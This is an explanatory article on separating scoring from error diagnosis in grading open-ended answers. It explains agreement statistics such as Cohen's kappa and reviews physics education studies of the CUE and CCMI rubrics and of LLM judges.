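# Separating scores from error diagnosis when grading open-ended AI answers

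## What a score and an error diagnosis each record, and how grader agreement is measured

An open-ended question asks people to answer in their own words or working instead of picking from a list of options. Teachers grade such answers every day, and developers of language models now do so on a far larger scale. A program cannot simply compare a medical explanation, a translation or a piece of code with an answer key, because each can be right in many different forms. People grade these answers both to give each one a score that another grader would also give and to find out what went wrong in it.

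A physics question asks students for the acceleration of a ball, thrown straight up, at its highest point. One student answers, "Zero, because the ball has stopped." A grader assigning points gives this 0 out of 1, since the acceleration is 9.8 metres per second squared downwards for the whole flight. A grader diagnosing the error writes something like "takes zero velocity to mean zero acceleration". Another student answers "9.8 metres per second squared, upwards" and also gets 0, but the diagnosis is "right size, wrong direction". The scores are the same, though a teacher would want to tell the two students different things. The diagnosis also doesn't determine the score. One teacher might give half a mark for "right size, wrong direction" and another might not, and they won't agree until somebody writes down a rule.

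Scores from language models also lose information about the kind of error in an answer. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) reports the marks that three models gave to short answers already labelled by kind. On a scale from 0 to 4, OpenAI's GPT gave a mean of 1.55 to irrelevant answers, which miss the question, and 1.48 to contradictory answers, which conflict with the correct one. A reader couldn't tell the two kinds apart from a mark of about 1.5. DeepSeek's means were further apart, at 1.62 and 1.10, so how much of this information a score loses depends partly on the grader.

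### Rubrics, taxonomies and judges

A score rubric is a set of written rules for giving an answer points or pass/fail marks, meant to produce the same result whoever applies them. Its smallest part is the criterion, a statement that an answer either meets or does not, such as "gives the direction as downwards". *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds that criteria should not overlap and that a grader should be able to check each one separately. Holistic rubrics give one overall score, while those that *Autorubric* (2026) calls analytic give a separate score for each criterion.

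An analytic rubric shows where a student lost points but not why, although it can look like a diagnosis. For example, the criterion "gives the direction as downwards" is marked as failed whether the student wrote "zero", wrote "upwards", or knew the direction but forgot to mention it.

To tell these apart, a grader needs an error taxonomy, which is a set of named categories for what went wrong that carries no points. Building one requires decisions that never come up in scoring. For instance, *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) presents a taxonomy of the errors that language models make when they answer questions about scholarly papers. At one stage, the taxonomy included a group of codes for misleading content. *An Expert Schema* dropped the group because many different errors can mislead a reader, so "misleading" describes a consequence without identifying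 the error.

Taxonomies of student errors often focus on misconceptions, which are wrong ideas that a person applies across several questions. A single answer rarely shows whether an error is a misconception or a slip on that one question. The student who wrote "zero" may believe that nothing at rest can accelerate, or may have misread "acceleration" as "velocity". Writers of multiple-choice tests do some of the work of distinguishing misconceptions from slips beforehand, by choosing wrong options (distractors) that each match a known misconception. With open-ended answers, someone has to do this afterwards from what the student wrote.

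Physics education researchers have tried using separate rubrics for scoring and error diagnosis. *Assessing Learning Outcomes in Middle-Division Classical Mechanics* (Caballero, Doughty and colleagues, 2016) describes two rubrics for a mechanics test. The first scores mastery based on the final answer and gives little or no credit for intermediate steps. The second, a planned "difficulties rubric", is an error taxonomy that links written evidence in an answer to a claim about the student's difficulty.

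LLM judges now do much of the grading of AI output. These are language models that receive an answer and a rubric and return a grade. *PReMISE* (2026) points out that developers who edit the rubric change what they are measuring, even if they keep the same model.

*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared three inexpensive 2025 models with a human instructor on 3,041 student answers to computer science questions. The models' total scores tracked the instructor's grades fairly closely, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the two sets of grades rise and fall exactly together. But the models pointed out a misconception in only 5% to 7% of their written comments, compared with 15% for the instructor. On the weakest answers, which the instructor had graded 0 to 2 out of 10, the instructor's share rose to 31.5%, while the models' shares hardly changed. The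 models also gave separate scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology, but these correlated with one another at 0.82 to 0.99, so they added very little information beyond the total.

The study by Zhao and colleagues shows that the models did not volunteer a diagnosis along with a good score, but it does not show that they would be unable to produce one if given a taxonomy. The study found misconceptions by searching the comments for wording such as "incorrect", and the models' comments were less than half as long as the instructor's. The output format also had no slot for the kind of error. *SketchJudge* (2026), a benchmark for grading hand-drawn diagrams, measures scoring and diagnosis separately. It reports how often a model correctly marks a diagram as right or wrong, and then, only for diagrams that both the model and the reference labels count as wrong, how well the model names the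 errors.

### Three meanings of "untrained"

An untrained grader has the rubric but has not practiced using it or gone through calibration, in which graders mark the same sample answers and compare results. Untrained graders can otherwise be very different from one another.

One kind of grader is a subject expert who has never seen the rubric. Caballero and colleagues had this person in mind when they wrote for "faculty with no training". A physics professor can recognise a correct answer in a form the rubric does not list, and will know what an ambiguous criterion probably means.

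A lay grader can do neither, because they lack the subject knowledge of the people who wrote the rubric. If the rubric doesn't cover an answer, they guess, and two lay graders may well guess differently.

An untrained grader can also be a language model that receives only the rubric text and the answer. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) requires this setup and warns against criteria that rest on implicit facts, because an automatic judge cannot verify them from the wording alone. It also counts vague and overlapping criteria as faults. Although such a model may have read more physics than the professor, it is untrained in the sense that nobody has shown it graded examples or adjusted it to the habits of human graders, such as an unwritten habit of always forgiving a missing unit.

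A study in which professors agree after a brief look at the rubric is weak evidence that lay graders would agree, and not much better evidence that models would.

Error taxonomies usually go to trained coders, who have practised applying the categories and settled their disagreements with other coders. This training can greatly improve agreement. *Effect of standardized training* measured agreement between pairs of inexperienced raters using the Cochrane risk of bias tool, which reviewers use to judge whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its result. Agreement on each item ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 after standardized training and from 0.00 to 0.38 after minimal training, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A rubric for untrained graders has to make up for the missing training through its wording alone, or require only judgements simple enough not to need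 training.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

That comparison uses Cohen's kappa. A simpler measure is percent agreement, the share of answers to which two graders give the same mark, but it includes agreement by chance. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives the example of an observer who says "No" to 80 of 100 cases and a colleague who says "No" to all of them without looking. They agree on 80% of the cases. An LLM judge that passed every answer would likewise show high agreement with another grader on a batch where most answers deserve to pass.

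Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the percent agreement written as a proportion. "Expected" is the product of the two graders' pass rates plus the product of their fail rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Bland's two observers have a kappa of exactly 0.

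Suppose two graders mark two batches of 100 answers as pass or fail. In each batch they disagree on 12 answers, with each grader passing six that the other fails.

| | Mostly passes | Half passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass | 80 | 44 |
| Both graders fail | 8 | 44 |
| Only grader A passes | 6 | 6 |
| Only grader B passes | 6 | 6 |
| Observed agreement | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Expected agreement | 0.76 | 0.50 |
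| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.76 |

In the mostly passing batch, each grader passes 86 answers and fails 14. Expected agreement is 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.759, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.759) / (1 − 0.759), or about 0.50. In the evenly split batch, each grader passes 50 answers and fails 50. Expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76.

It is tempting to conclude that the graders did better work on the evenly split batch. They need not have. Bland gives a formula for kappa when each grader marks any answer correctly with the same probability q, whatever mark it deserves, and a proportion p of the answers deserve a pass:

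kappa = p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² + p(1 − p)]

If each grader is right with probability q and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on a share 2q(1 − q) of the answers. A disagreement rate of 12% therefore implies that each is right about 93.6% of the time. With that q, the formula gives a kappa of 0.76 if half the answers deserve a pass and 0.50 if 91.3% do. The same two graders could therefore produce both columns of the table, with the difference due entirely to the share of answers that deserve a pass.

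Kappa becomes almost useless when nearly all ratings fall in one category. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two people checked whether 100 edited texts had changed in the intended way. One said yes to all 100 and the other to 98, so they agreed on 98%, but their kappa was 0.00. Percent agreement alone is not a good replacement, because it can overrate a grader who never fails an answer. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) recommends reporting several measures, along with how often each rater used each category, so that readers can see which of the two situations the graders were in.

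Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so marks of 3 and 4 out of 5 count as closer than marks of 1 and 5. *Rating Roulette* (2025) notes that Krippendorff's alpha can handle varying numbers of graders, missing marks and different kinds of scale, whereas Cohen's kappa requires the same two raters on every item. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that almost no evaluation of AI agents meets that requirement. When F1 is used to compare two graders, it measures their agreement on one category. It is twice the number of answers that both put in that category, divided by the sum of the two graders' totals for it. In the batch of mostly passes, F1 is 0.93 for passes and only 0.57 for fails, a difference that the 88% agreement figure does not show.

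Researchers often describe kappa values with labels from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. A kappa below 0 is "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis. Vanbelle and colleagues advise against using the labels at all, because the level of agreement needed depends on the use, people apply the labels to statistics they were never made for, and a label ignores sampling error. Sampling error is a serious problem in small samples. By Bland's formula for the standard error, the kappa of 0.50 above has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.77, so a hundred answers are too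 few to tell whether agreement is "fair" or "substantial".

### Reliability and validity

These statistics all measure reliability (whether graders agree), not validity (whether the score means what its users think it means). If the answer key for the ball question mistakenly lists "zero" as correct, every grader who follows it will give full marks to a student who thinks a stopped ball has no acceleration. Kappa will be 1, even though the question was meant to catch that mistake.

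In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave identical criterion texts to three language models and to Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without written explanations. On HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated assistant replies, the four judges agreed with one another at a weighted kappa of 0.66 and with the human ratings at 0.31. The judges agreed more with one another than with people on all seven sets that used graded scales. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

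Part of that gap may come from different instructions, since the human raters worked from each benchmark's own guidelines and the judges read rewritten criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch raise the possibility that the raters followed conventions that weren't in the rubric. Whatever the cause, anyone who looked only at agreement among the judges would have missed the problem, and adding another similar model to the panel would probably have made the figures look even more reassuring.

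A judge can give consistent answers and still be wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, asked models to choose the better of two answers, repeated the test, and swapped the order of the answers. The small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability, but it picked the answer in one particular position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge with no position preference.

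Checking validity therefore requires evidence from outside the grading, such as results on a separate exam or interviews in which students explain their answers. Diagnoses need this evidence more than scores do, because graders must also infer why the student went wrong. For example, two trained coders can agree that a student thinks zero velocity means zero acceleration when the student only misread the question.

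## An electrostatics test with one rubric for scoring and diagnosis

Physics education researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder tried to score and diagnose answers with a single rubric before they split the work between two. They wrote the single rubric for the Colorado Upper-division Electrostatics diagnostic (CUE), a test for third-year students who have just taken a course on the fields of stationary charges. Only one of its 17 questions is plain multiple choice. Three more offer options but give credit only to students who explain their choice, and the rest require written answers, sketches or formulas. Chasteen and Pollock, in *A Research-Based Approach to Assessing Student Learning Issues in Upper-Division Electricity & Magnetism*, name two central goals for the test: to measure the effect of redesigned courses, which requires comparable scores, and to document what students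 find difficult, which requires a diagnosis.

The written format came from the physics faculty, whose agreed learning goals for the course stressed producing and justifying an answer (Wilcox, Caballero and colleagues, 2014, *Development and Uses of Upper-division Conceptual Assessments*). A student can often recognise a correct option without being able to produce it. *Coupled Multiple-response vs. Free-response Conceptual Assessment* (Wilcox and Pollock, 2014) adds a practical reason. So few people had studied students' difficulties at this level that the developers had little to build tempting distractors from. They expected the written answers to supply the material for a multiple-choice version later.

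### Points for each common idea

The developers wrote the rubric by going through answers from classroom trials, identifying the common ideas on each question and agreeing on how many points each idea deserved. The rubric was 11 pages long, according to *Tapping into Juniors' Understanding of E&M* (Chasteen and Pollock, 2009). A grader matches an answer to the listed ideas and awards their points, so a single reading gives both a score and some indication of what the student was thinking.

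In Question 7, for example, a solid insulating sphere has charge density ρ(r) = ρ₀ exp(−r²/a²), where r is the distance from its centre. Students name the easiest method for finding the electric field or potential at a point P and explain their choice, without solving the problem. The best choice is Gauss's law, which relates the field over a closed surface to the charge inside it. Because the density depends only on r, the field has the same strength everywhere on a sphere drawn around the centre, and the problem reduces to 4πr²E = Q/ε₀, where Q is the charge inside that sphere. Direct integration, which adds up the contribution of every bit of charge, also works but takes much longer.

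| Part of the answer | What the student gives | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Method (3 points) | Gauss's law | 3 |
| | Direct integration | 1 |
| Explanation (2 points) | Why Gauss's law applies, mentioning the surface or the symmetry | 2 |
| | A drawing of the correct surface | 1 |
| | How to solve the problem with Gauss's law | 0 to 1 |
| | For direct integration, a poor account of how to do the integral | 0.5 |

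Suppose a student writes "Gauss's law, using a sphere through P". One grader might give the full 5 points because the student mentioned the surface. Another might give 4 because the student said how to use the law but not why. Both graders can cite a line of the rubric to justify their score. The line worth "0 to 1" has no rule for choosing a value within the range, and the only guide to what counts as a poor explanation is one example, a student who just writes down Coulomb's law.

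The total also leaves out some of the diagnosis. A student who names Gauss's law without giving a reason gets 3 points. A student who chooses direct integration and explains the integral well could apparently also get 3, with 1 point for the method and 2 for the explanation. A teacher would have to look at which rubric lines the grader used to see what help each student needs.

Question 9 asks about the potential far from a charged sphere when the potential at the centre is set to zero, and the grader has to follow the student's argument. Chasteen and Pollock quote two students who both correctly chose "negative". One wrote that V is a negative quantity, so if it is 0 at the centre it must be negative far away, and got 3 points out of 10 for knowing that the potential falls with distance. The other got all 10 points by starting from the usual convention of zero potential at infinity, noting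 that the centre is then positive, and concluding that lowering the potential at the centre to zero makes it negative at infinity.

### What reliable scores cost

Two graders trained by grading some exams and discussing the points in detail, then tested the rubric on 36 exams from another university. Chasteen and Pollock report that the graders' total scores were within 10% of each other on every exam and within 5% on 76% of them. PhysPort, a website that catalogues physics tests, gives almost the same figures for the CUE, with scores within 10% on every test and within 5% on 74% of them.

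The graders agreed less closely on single questions than on whole exams. With each question rescaled to 100 points, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores averaged 12.3 points and reached 28 on the worst question. For whole exams it was only 3.7, largely because a generous mark on one question tends to cancel a harsh mark on another. If the differences on the 19 separately graded parts were independent and the parts had equal weight, a standard deviation of 12.3 on each would shrink to about 3 on the total. The totals also included blank answers, on which any two graders will agree, while the single-question figures excluded them. The rubric was therefore good enough for comparing classes, but less reliable for judging one student's answer to one question.

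Whether two graders agree also depends on how agreement is defined. The 2009 paper counted marks as "close" if they differed by at most 20%, which is 1 point on a 5-point question. Wilcox and colleagues describe the final rubric's reliability as "substantial" using a stricter definition, a difference of at most 10% on each question. The graders who gave 4 and 5 for "a sphere through P" agree under the first definition but not the second. Unlike kappa, neither definition corrects for chance agreement.

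All of these figures come from trained graders. According to the record for the main validation paper, *Colorado Upper-Division Electrostatics diagnostic* (Chasteen, Pepper and colleagues, 2012), graders must complete a calibration exercise before they compare their scores with the published ones, which came from 535 students at seven institutions. A new grader scores 10 to 15 sample exams and checks the results against established scores, which takes roughly 5 hours.

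Five hours is a lot to ask of an instructor who will use the rubric once a year. Advanced physics classes are small. Two of the outside courses in the 2009 trial had 6 and 12 students, so their instructors would have graded about as many practice exams as real ones, or more. Wilcox (2015) reports in *New Tools for Investigating Student Learning in Upper-division Electrostatics* that a significant fraction of instructors outside Colorado sent their students' exams to the Colorado group instead of grading them themselves. This kept the scores comparable, but it limited use of the test to what the group had time to grade.

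### A quantum test whose rubric was never finished

The group had more trouble with the Quantum Mechanics Assessment Tool (QMAT), a 14-question test it began shortly after the CUE. Its questions were even more open than the CUE's. For example, students had to "list important qualitative features" of something, or describe in words and pictures how the real and imaginary parts of a quantum state change over time. A rubric for the first task has to specify which features are important, how many earn full marks, and whether a wrong one cancels a right one. Wilcox and colleagues say such questions drew rich answers but made it hard to write unambiguous criteria.

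The postdoc in charge of the QMAT left before the group had finished testing the rubric's reliability, and the project stopped. Nobody can tell whether a few more rounds of revision would have fixed the rubric. The CUE rubric had needed several rounds of revision and a postdoc's dedicated work.

The answers were still useful for diagnosis. About half the students agreed that applying the Hamiltonian, the operator that represents a system's energy, to a quantum state gives information about how the state will change. Only a quarter could also explain why. Many of those who disagreed pointed out that the Hamiltonian did not depend on time, which gives a teacher something specific to address. But the figure of a quarter depended on someone's judgment of which justifications were good enough, and the group never published a check on whether other graders would have accepted the same ones.

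The group wrote narrower questions with simpler scoring rules for its later tests. It also tried to rescue the CUE and the QMAT by giving students answer options.

### Correct answers that did not fit

Trained graders can agree with one another while using categories that don't suit the students. Oregon State University teaches the same physics in an unusual order, with courses built around ideas such as symmetry and energy. When its researchers started grading, they found many answers, including some they considered correct, that did not seem to fit the rubric (Zwolak and Manogue, 2015, *Assessing student reasoning in upper-division electricity and magnetism at Oregon State University*). An earlier paper from the same university, Zwolak, Kustusch and Manogue's *Re–thinking the Rubric for Grading the CUE*, had already argued that the rubric was particularly aligned with what Colorado taught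 and how.

Question 5 asks about a charged sphere with an off-centre cavity. The easiest method is superposition, which treats the object as a complete sphere plus a smaller one of opposite charge and adds their fields. Zwolak and Manogue compared 37 relevant answers from each university. At Colorado, where the course materials stress the word, 81% of the students wrote "superposition", compared with 22% at Oregon State. Yet only about 30% of the relevant answers at either university were clearly correct, so the word was a poor guide to understanding. Most of the other answers either added charges instead of fields or left it unclear what was being added. The rubric had an entry for adding charges but none for the unclear answers or for adding potentials, although the question allowed students to find the potential.

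Zwolak and Manogue drew up their own categories, based first on what the student was adding and then on whether the word appeared. The categories carried no points, which in effect separated the diagnosis from the scoring rubric for that question.

Question 16 is whether the dipole moment of four point charges is zero. Around 17% of Oregon State students answered that it was zero by symmetry, without explaining further. They had recently finished a course called Symmetries, where such arguments were common. The rubric required them to mention pairs of opposite dipoles that cancel, so their answers could not get full credit. A low mark might mean that a student did not understand dipoles, or only that the student had learned to justify answers differently. More hours of calibration would not help distinguish the two, because graders would only learn to mark such answers down more consistently.

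The misfit affected only part of the test. On 11 of the first 12 questions, average scores at the two universities were within 10% of each other. Some of the large gaps also reflected differences in teaching. Oregon State students did much worse on question 1, which requires separation of variables. Zwolak and Manogue found no sign that the rubric caused this gap, and noted that these students had met the technique mainly in quantum mechanics.

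### Letting students select their reasons

In the coupled multiple-response test that the Colorado group developed to replace the written CUE, students match their answers to ideas, a task graders did before. Students pick a method and then tick every statement that supports their choice. The developers took the statements from several semesters of written answers. They had first tried ordinary multiple choice, but one right option per question could not represent the many students whose reasons were partly right.

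Question 3 concerns a neutral cube with positive charge towards one end and negative charge towards the other, seen from 50 side-lengths away. From that distance it looks like a dipole, so the best method is a multipole expansion, which approximates a distant object by a series of simple charge arrangements. Choosing it earns 3 points. Students can earn up to 2 more by ticking that the cube will look like a dipole (1 point), that the observation point is far away (1.5) or that the symmetry needed for other methods is missing (0.5). A student who picks direct integration gets 1 point, plus half a point for the reason that goes with it. Students lose points for reasons that conflict with their chosen method, which limits the reward for guessing. Random answers averaged 13% across 100 sets, compared with the 20% to 25% typical of ordinary multiple choice. Someone still has to type the answers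 into a spreadsheet, which then scores them without a grader having to interpret anything.

Wilcox and Pollock (2013), in *Multiple-choice Assessment for Upper-division Electricity and Magnetism*, reported a first trial with 25 students on each version. Their 2014 comparison covered two semesters, with each class split into halves matched on midterm marks. The 45 students who took the new version averaged 54.3%, and the 49 who wrote their answers averaged 54.6%. Scores on each version correlated with course exams at 0.79, and both versions took about 35 minutes. The close match depended on partial credit. When Wilcox and Pollock rescored the new version as all or nothing, its average fell to 42.8%.

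That is good evidence that the new version can replace the old one for comparing classes at Colorado, though the groups were so small that a true difference of several points could have gone unnoticed. No student took both versions, so the comparison can't show whether a student would score the same on each.

The new version records less about reasoning. Wilcox and Pollock compared the written explanations for questions 1 to 7 with the new version's statements. On average, 74% of the students who gave an explanation gave one that matched at least one statement. The other 26% matched none, and 11% had given sound reasons that were not on the list. Wilcox and Pollock estimate that the new format loses a third of the information about reasoning, counting students whose explanations matched only in part.

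Even the researchers found the sorting difficult, mainly when judging why a student had chosen a method. On the first batch of exams, two coders agreed on the method 96% of the time, but they assigned exactly the same set of reasons only 65% of the time before discussing their differences. After that discussion, exact agreement on the reasons rose to 89% on the next batch.

Printed reasons can also change what students think. On question 3, more students found the right method in the new version, and interviews suggested that the statement about the dipole had pointed them to it. On question 5, a tempting statement seems to have led some students to Gauss's law, which is wrong there. At Oregon State, the average on the dipole question was 7.2% in the written version and 50% in the new one. Zwolak and Manogue could not fully explain the jump. Only 21 students took the new version, and the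 question had changed from judging one arrangement of charges to choosing among four. But about 42% of students had left the written question blank or answered "I don't know", and recognising an answer is easier than producing one.

The new version still allows some diagnosis. In Wilcox and Pollock (2015), *Validation and analysis of the coupled multiple response Colorado upper-division electrostatics (CUE)*, 421 students at nine institutions took it, and most gave reasons that fitted their chosen method even when the method was wrong. For instance, students who chose Gauss's law on question 5 tended to tick that the position of the cavity doesn't matter, a specific mistake that a teacher can correct. PhysPort now lists the written CUE as replaced by this version, though *Resource Letter RBAI-1* (Madsen, McKagan and Sayre, 2016), a guide to physics tests for instructors, still recommended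 the written one to anyone who wanted a closer look at how their students reason.

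## A classical mechanics test with separate rubrics for scoring and diagnosis

For a later test, the Colorado group kept written answers but wrote one rubric for scoring them and another for diagnosing errors. The Colorado Classical Mechanics/Math Methods Instrument (CCMI) covers the first half of a two-semester mechanics course, which Colorado students take in their second year. Its nine core questions are worth 33 points, and two optional multiple-choice questions cover topics that many courses barely touch. Students have 50 minutes for tasks such as solving simple differential equations, finding equilibrium points on a map of potential energy and splitting a velocity into components. The result does not count towards their grades.

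The researchers began much as they had with the electrostatics test (the CUE), by sorting students' answers into categories that would each carry points. They decided on two rubrics after instructors at Colorado and elsewhere asked for a quick score to compare with other semesters and universities. The CUE's rubric took hours to learn. Caballero and Pollock (2013) wrote in *Assessing Student Learning in Middle-Division Classical Mechanics/Math Methods* that they would "decouple" scoring from diagnosis, so that instructors and researchers could each read the answers in the way that suited their interests and time. Doughty and Caballero (2014) published both rubrics for one question in *Rubric Design for Separating the Roles of Open-Ended Assessments*.

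### One question and its two rubrics

In that question, a particle of mass m moves along the x-axis between two objects that attract it. The object at x = 0 pulls with a force proportional to the square of its distance from the particle, with constant c. The object at x = 10 pulls with a force inversely proportional to its distance from the particle, with constant k. Students write a differential equation for the particle's position over time but do not have to solve it.

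The particle is a distance x from one object and 10 − x from the other. The object at 0 pulls it in the negative direction and the object at 10 pulls it in the positive direction. By Newton's second law, the sum of the forces equals mass times acceleration, so the answer is

mx″ = −cx² + k/(10 − x)

where x″, the second derivative of position, is the acceleration.

The score rubric uses mastery scoring. Graders look only at the final equation, start from 4 points and subtract for each error they find.

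| Error in the final equation | Points lost |
|---|---|
| The mass is missing | 0.5 |
| c or k is missing | 1, even if both are |
| The force depends on distance in the wrong way | 1 for each term |
| The sign is wrong | 1 for each term |
| The answer is something else, such as a first-order equation or no differential equation at all | 4 |

Physics faculty at Colorado decided how many points to deduct for each error. They first ranked the questions by the importance of the skills tested, which determined how many points each question was worth. Then they ranked the errors within each question by severity. A missing mass loses half as many points as a wrong sign because this group thought it was a smaller mistake, though another department might disagree. Doughty and Caballero think graders don't have to agree with the point scheme, as long as they get consistent scores from it.

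The difficulties rubric began with a task analysis, a list of the steps needed to solve a problem. For this problem, a student has to picture the situation, express both distances in terms of x, write the size of each force, work out the directions, add the forces and recognise that the total equals mx″. Six Colorado students thought aloud while taking the test, using pens that synchronised their writing with their speech. The students went through the steps in different orders, so the researchers did not treat the list as a fixed sequence. They grouped the errors in students' written answers by step and noted what each error suggested about the student.

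| Category | Claim about the student | Evidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Does not distinguish the two distances, or does so incorrectly | The same distance in both forces, or a wrong expression for the second |
| Force terms | Misrepresents the description of the forces | Wrong use of distance in a force term, or missing constants |
| Sign | Gets the directions wrong, or represents them wrongly | No minus sign, or a minus sign on the wrong term |
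| Structure | Has difficulty turning the forces into a differential equation | Missing mass, mixed variables, a first-order equation or plain function, or no final expression |
| Other approaches | Recalls a standard equation, or combines the given symbols in some other way | A generic equation that ignores the description, or c, k and x in an unrelated expression |

### Four answers under both rubrics

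| Student's answer | Score | Category of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| mx″ = cx² − k/(10 − x) | 2 | Sign |
| mx″ = −1/x + 1/(10 − x) | 2 | Force terms |
| F₁ = −cx², F₂ = k/(10 − x), with no equation | 0 | Structure |
| x″ = −cx² + k/(10 − x) | 3.5 | Structure |

The student who reversed both signs loses a point for each. The student who wrote −1/x + 1/(10 − x) loses one point for leaving out the constants and another for using 1/x where the force should depend on x². Both get 2 out of 4, but they need different help. The first got the sizes of the forces right but the directions backwards, while the second got the directions right but apparently misread, or could not translate, the phrase "proportional to the square of the distance".

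The student who wrote only the two forces got both right, including their directions, and stopped one step before the end. Mastery scoring gives this answer no credit, the same as a blank page. Doughty and Caballero use the answer as an example in the difficulties rubric, where a teacher can see that the student can describe forces mathematically but gets stuck turning them into a differential equation. A class of such students would have the same average on this question as a class that had learned nothing about forces.

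The last answer in the table is correct except for the missing mass and scores 3.5, but it belongs to the same category as the answer with no equation. Answers with the same diagnosis can therefore receive almost any score, from 0 to 3.5, so assigning a fixed number of points to each category would not reproduce the scores.

Some errors are also harder to diagnose than to score. One example is the answer mx″ = −cx² + k/(x − 10). The difficulties rubric lists this as a mistake about the second distance, since the student wrote x − 10 instead of 10 − x. But k/(x − 10) equals −k/(10 − x), so a coder could just as reasonably call it a wrong sign. Graders who disagree about this will still give the same score of 3, because either error loses 1 point, unless one of them deducts for both. Coders who disagree will report different difficulties to the teacher, who may then work on the wrong one with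 the student.

The score rubric also has gaps. Doughty and Caballero's examples of structural difficulties include mx″ = −cr² + k/(10 − r), which uses x on one side and r on the other, but the score rubric does not cover this inconsistency. A grader could treat r as a miswritten x and give 4, subtract a point for each term and give 2, or decide that the answer fits none of the listed errors and give 0.

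On another question, Caballero and Pollock decided in advance how to score a similar case. Students have to write the area of a small patch on a cylinder of radius a, which is a dφ dz. Some write r dφ dz, which gets partial credit because interviews suggested that these students treated r as a constant and would probably set up a suitable integral. An answer of dφ dz gets no credit because its units are wrong. The researchers used diagnosis once, when deciding how much credit each answer would get in the score rubric, so graders don't have to repeat it.

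### How closely the graders agreed

Doughty and Caballero had three untrained graders independently score a random sample of 25 answers to the differential-equation question. All three gave the same score to 24 of the 25, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.95, which is very high agreement. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is wide, from about 80% to 99%.

The paper reports one value of this two-grader statistic for three graders, without explaining how it combined their results. It also doesn't report how the scores were spread. If most of the 25 answers were either perfect or completely wrong, agreeing on them would have been easy. Since all three graders were untrained, comparing their scores could not have exposed a misreading they shared.

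Caballero and colleagues later ran a larger trial, in which one trained and one untrained grader scored the papers of 100 students. The graders' totals differed by an average of 3.5% (± 2.7%, apparently the standard deviation), or about 1.2 points on the 33-point test. The totals were within 5% of each other for 79 students and within 10% for all but two. On the older test, the CUE, it had taken two trained graders to reach roughly the same agreement on whole-test scores.

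The kappa values look much worse at first.

| How the totals are compared | Kappa | How often totals 1.2 points apart would match |
|---|---|---|
| Exact totals | 0.23 | Never |
| Two-point bins | 0.47 | About 40% of the time |
| Four-point bins | 0.64 | About 70% of the time |

Kappa for exact totals counts a half-point difference as complete disagreement, and two careful graders will usually differ by half a point somewhere on a test with 22 separately marked parts. Binning removes many of these small differences. If one grader gives a total of 21.5 and the other gives 22.5, they still disagree with two-point bins, because the totals fall into 20–22 and 22–24. With four-point bins, both totals fall into 20–24 and count as agreement. The last column of the table assumes that bin boundaries fall at random, so totals 1.2 points apart have a 1.2 in 4 chance of landing on opposite sides of one.

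Wider bins also make chance agreement more likely, but here the observed agreement rose faster, so kappa went up. The increase came from a more lenient definition of agreement, not from more consistent grading. If a single bin covered the whole scale, the graders would agree on every test. The 0.64 is a fair figure for someone who only needs totals to within about 10%, but not for someone who wants to rank individual students. A weighted kappa would have made the bins unnecessary, but Caballero and colleagues do not report one.

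They do report kappa for each question.

| Question | Points | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching a resonance curve | 2 | 0.90 |
| Simple harmonic motion | 3 | 0.88 |
| Writing an integral for a mass | 3 | 0.78 |
| Reading a potential energy map | 5 | 0.75 |
| Writing a differential equation | 4 | 0.67 |
| Approximating with a Taylor series | 2 | 0.63 |
| Damped oscillator | 5 | 0.57 |
| Vector decomposition | 6 | 0.45 |
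| Solving common differential equations | 3 | 0.42 |

The two questions with the least agreement carry 9 of the 33 points. Caballero and colleagues suspect that these questions contribute to the differences in total scores, but they don't say what the graders disagreed about. Graders may have disagreed on the question about common differential equations because correct answers can look very different. Students must give the general solution of x″ = −A²x, which they can write as a single cosine with a phase, as a sine plus a cosine, or with complex exponentials. A grader has to recognise all of these as the same solution, and then decide how many points to deduct for a missing constant. The vector question asks for drawings as well as expressions in two coordinate systems, which gives graders more to disagree about.

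Lopsided marks can also lower kappa, but they are unlikely to be the main reason here. In Caballero and Pollock's data from 167 students, average marks on individual questions ranged from 30% to 65%.

The differential-equation question had a kappa of 0.95 in one study and 0.67 in the other. If the 0.95 came from the 96% agreement, chance agreement was about 20%. With the same chance agreement, a kappa of 0.67 would mean that the trained and untrained graders gave identical scores to only about 74% of the answers. That estimate is rough, since the mix of answers may have differed and the group revised the rubric's wording over the years. The 0.67 is still the better guide to what a new user should expect, because it comes from four times as many answers and one of the graders had practised using the rubric.

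### Narrower questions, and graders nobody described

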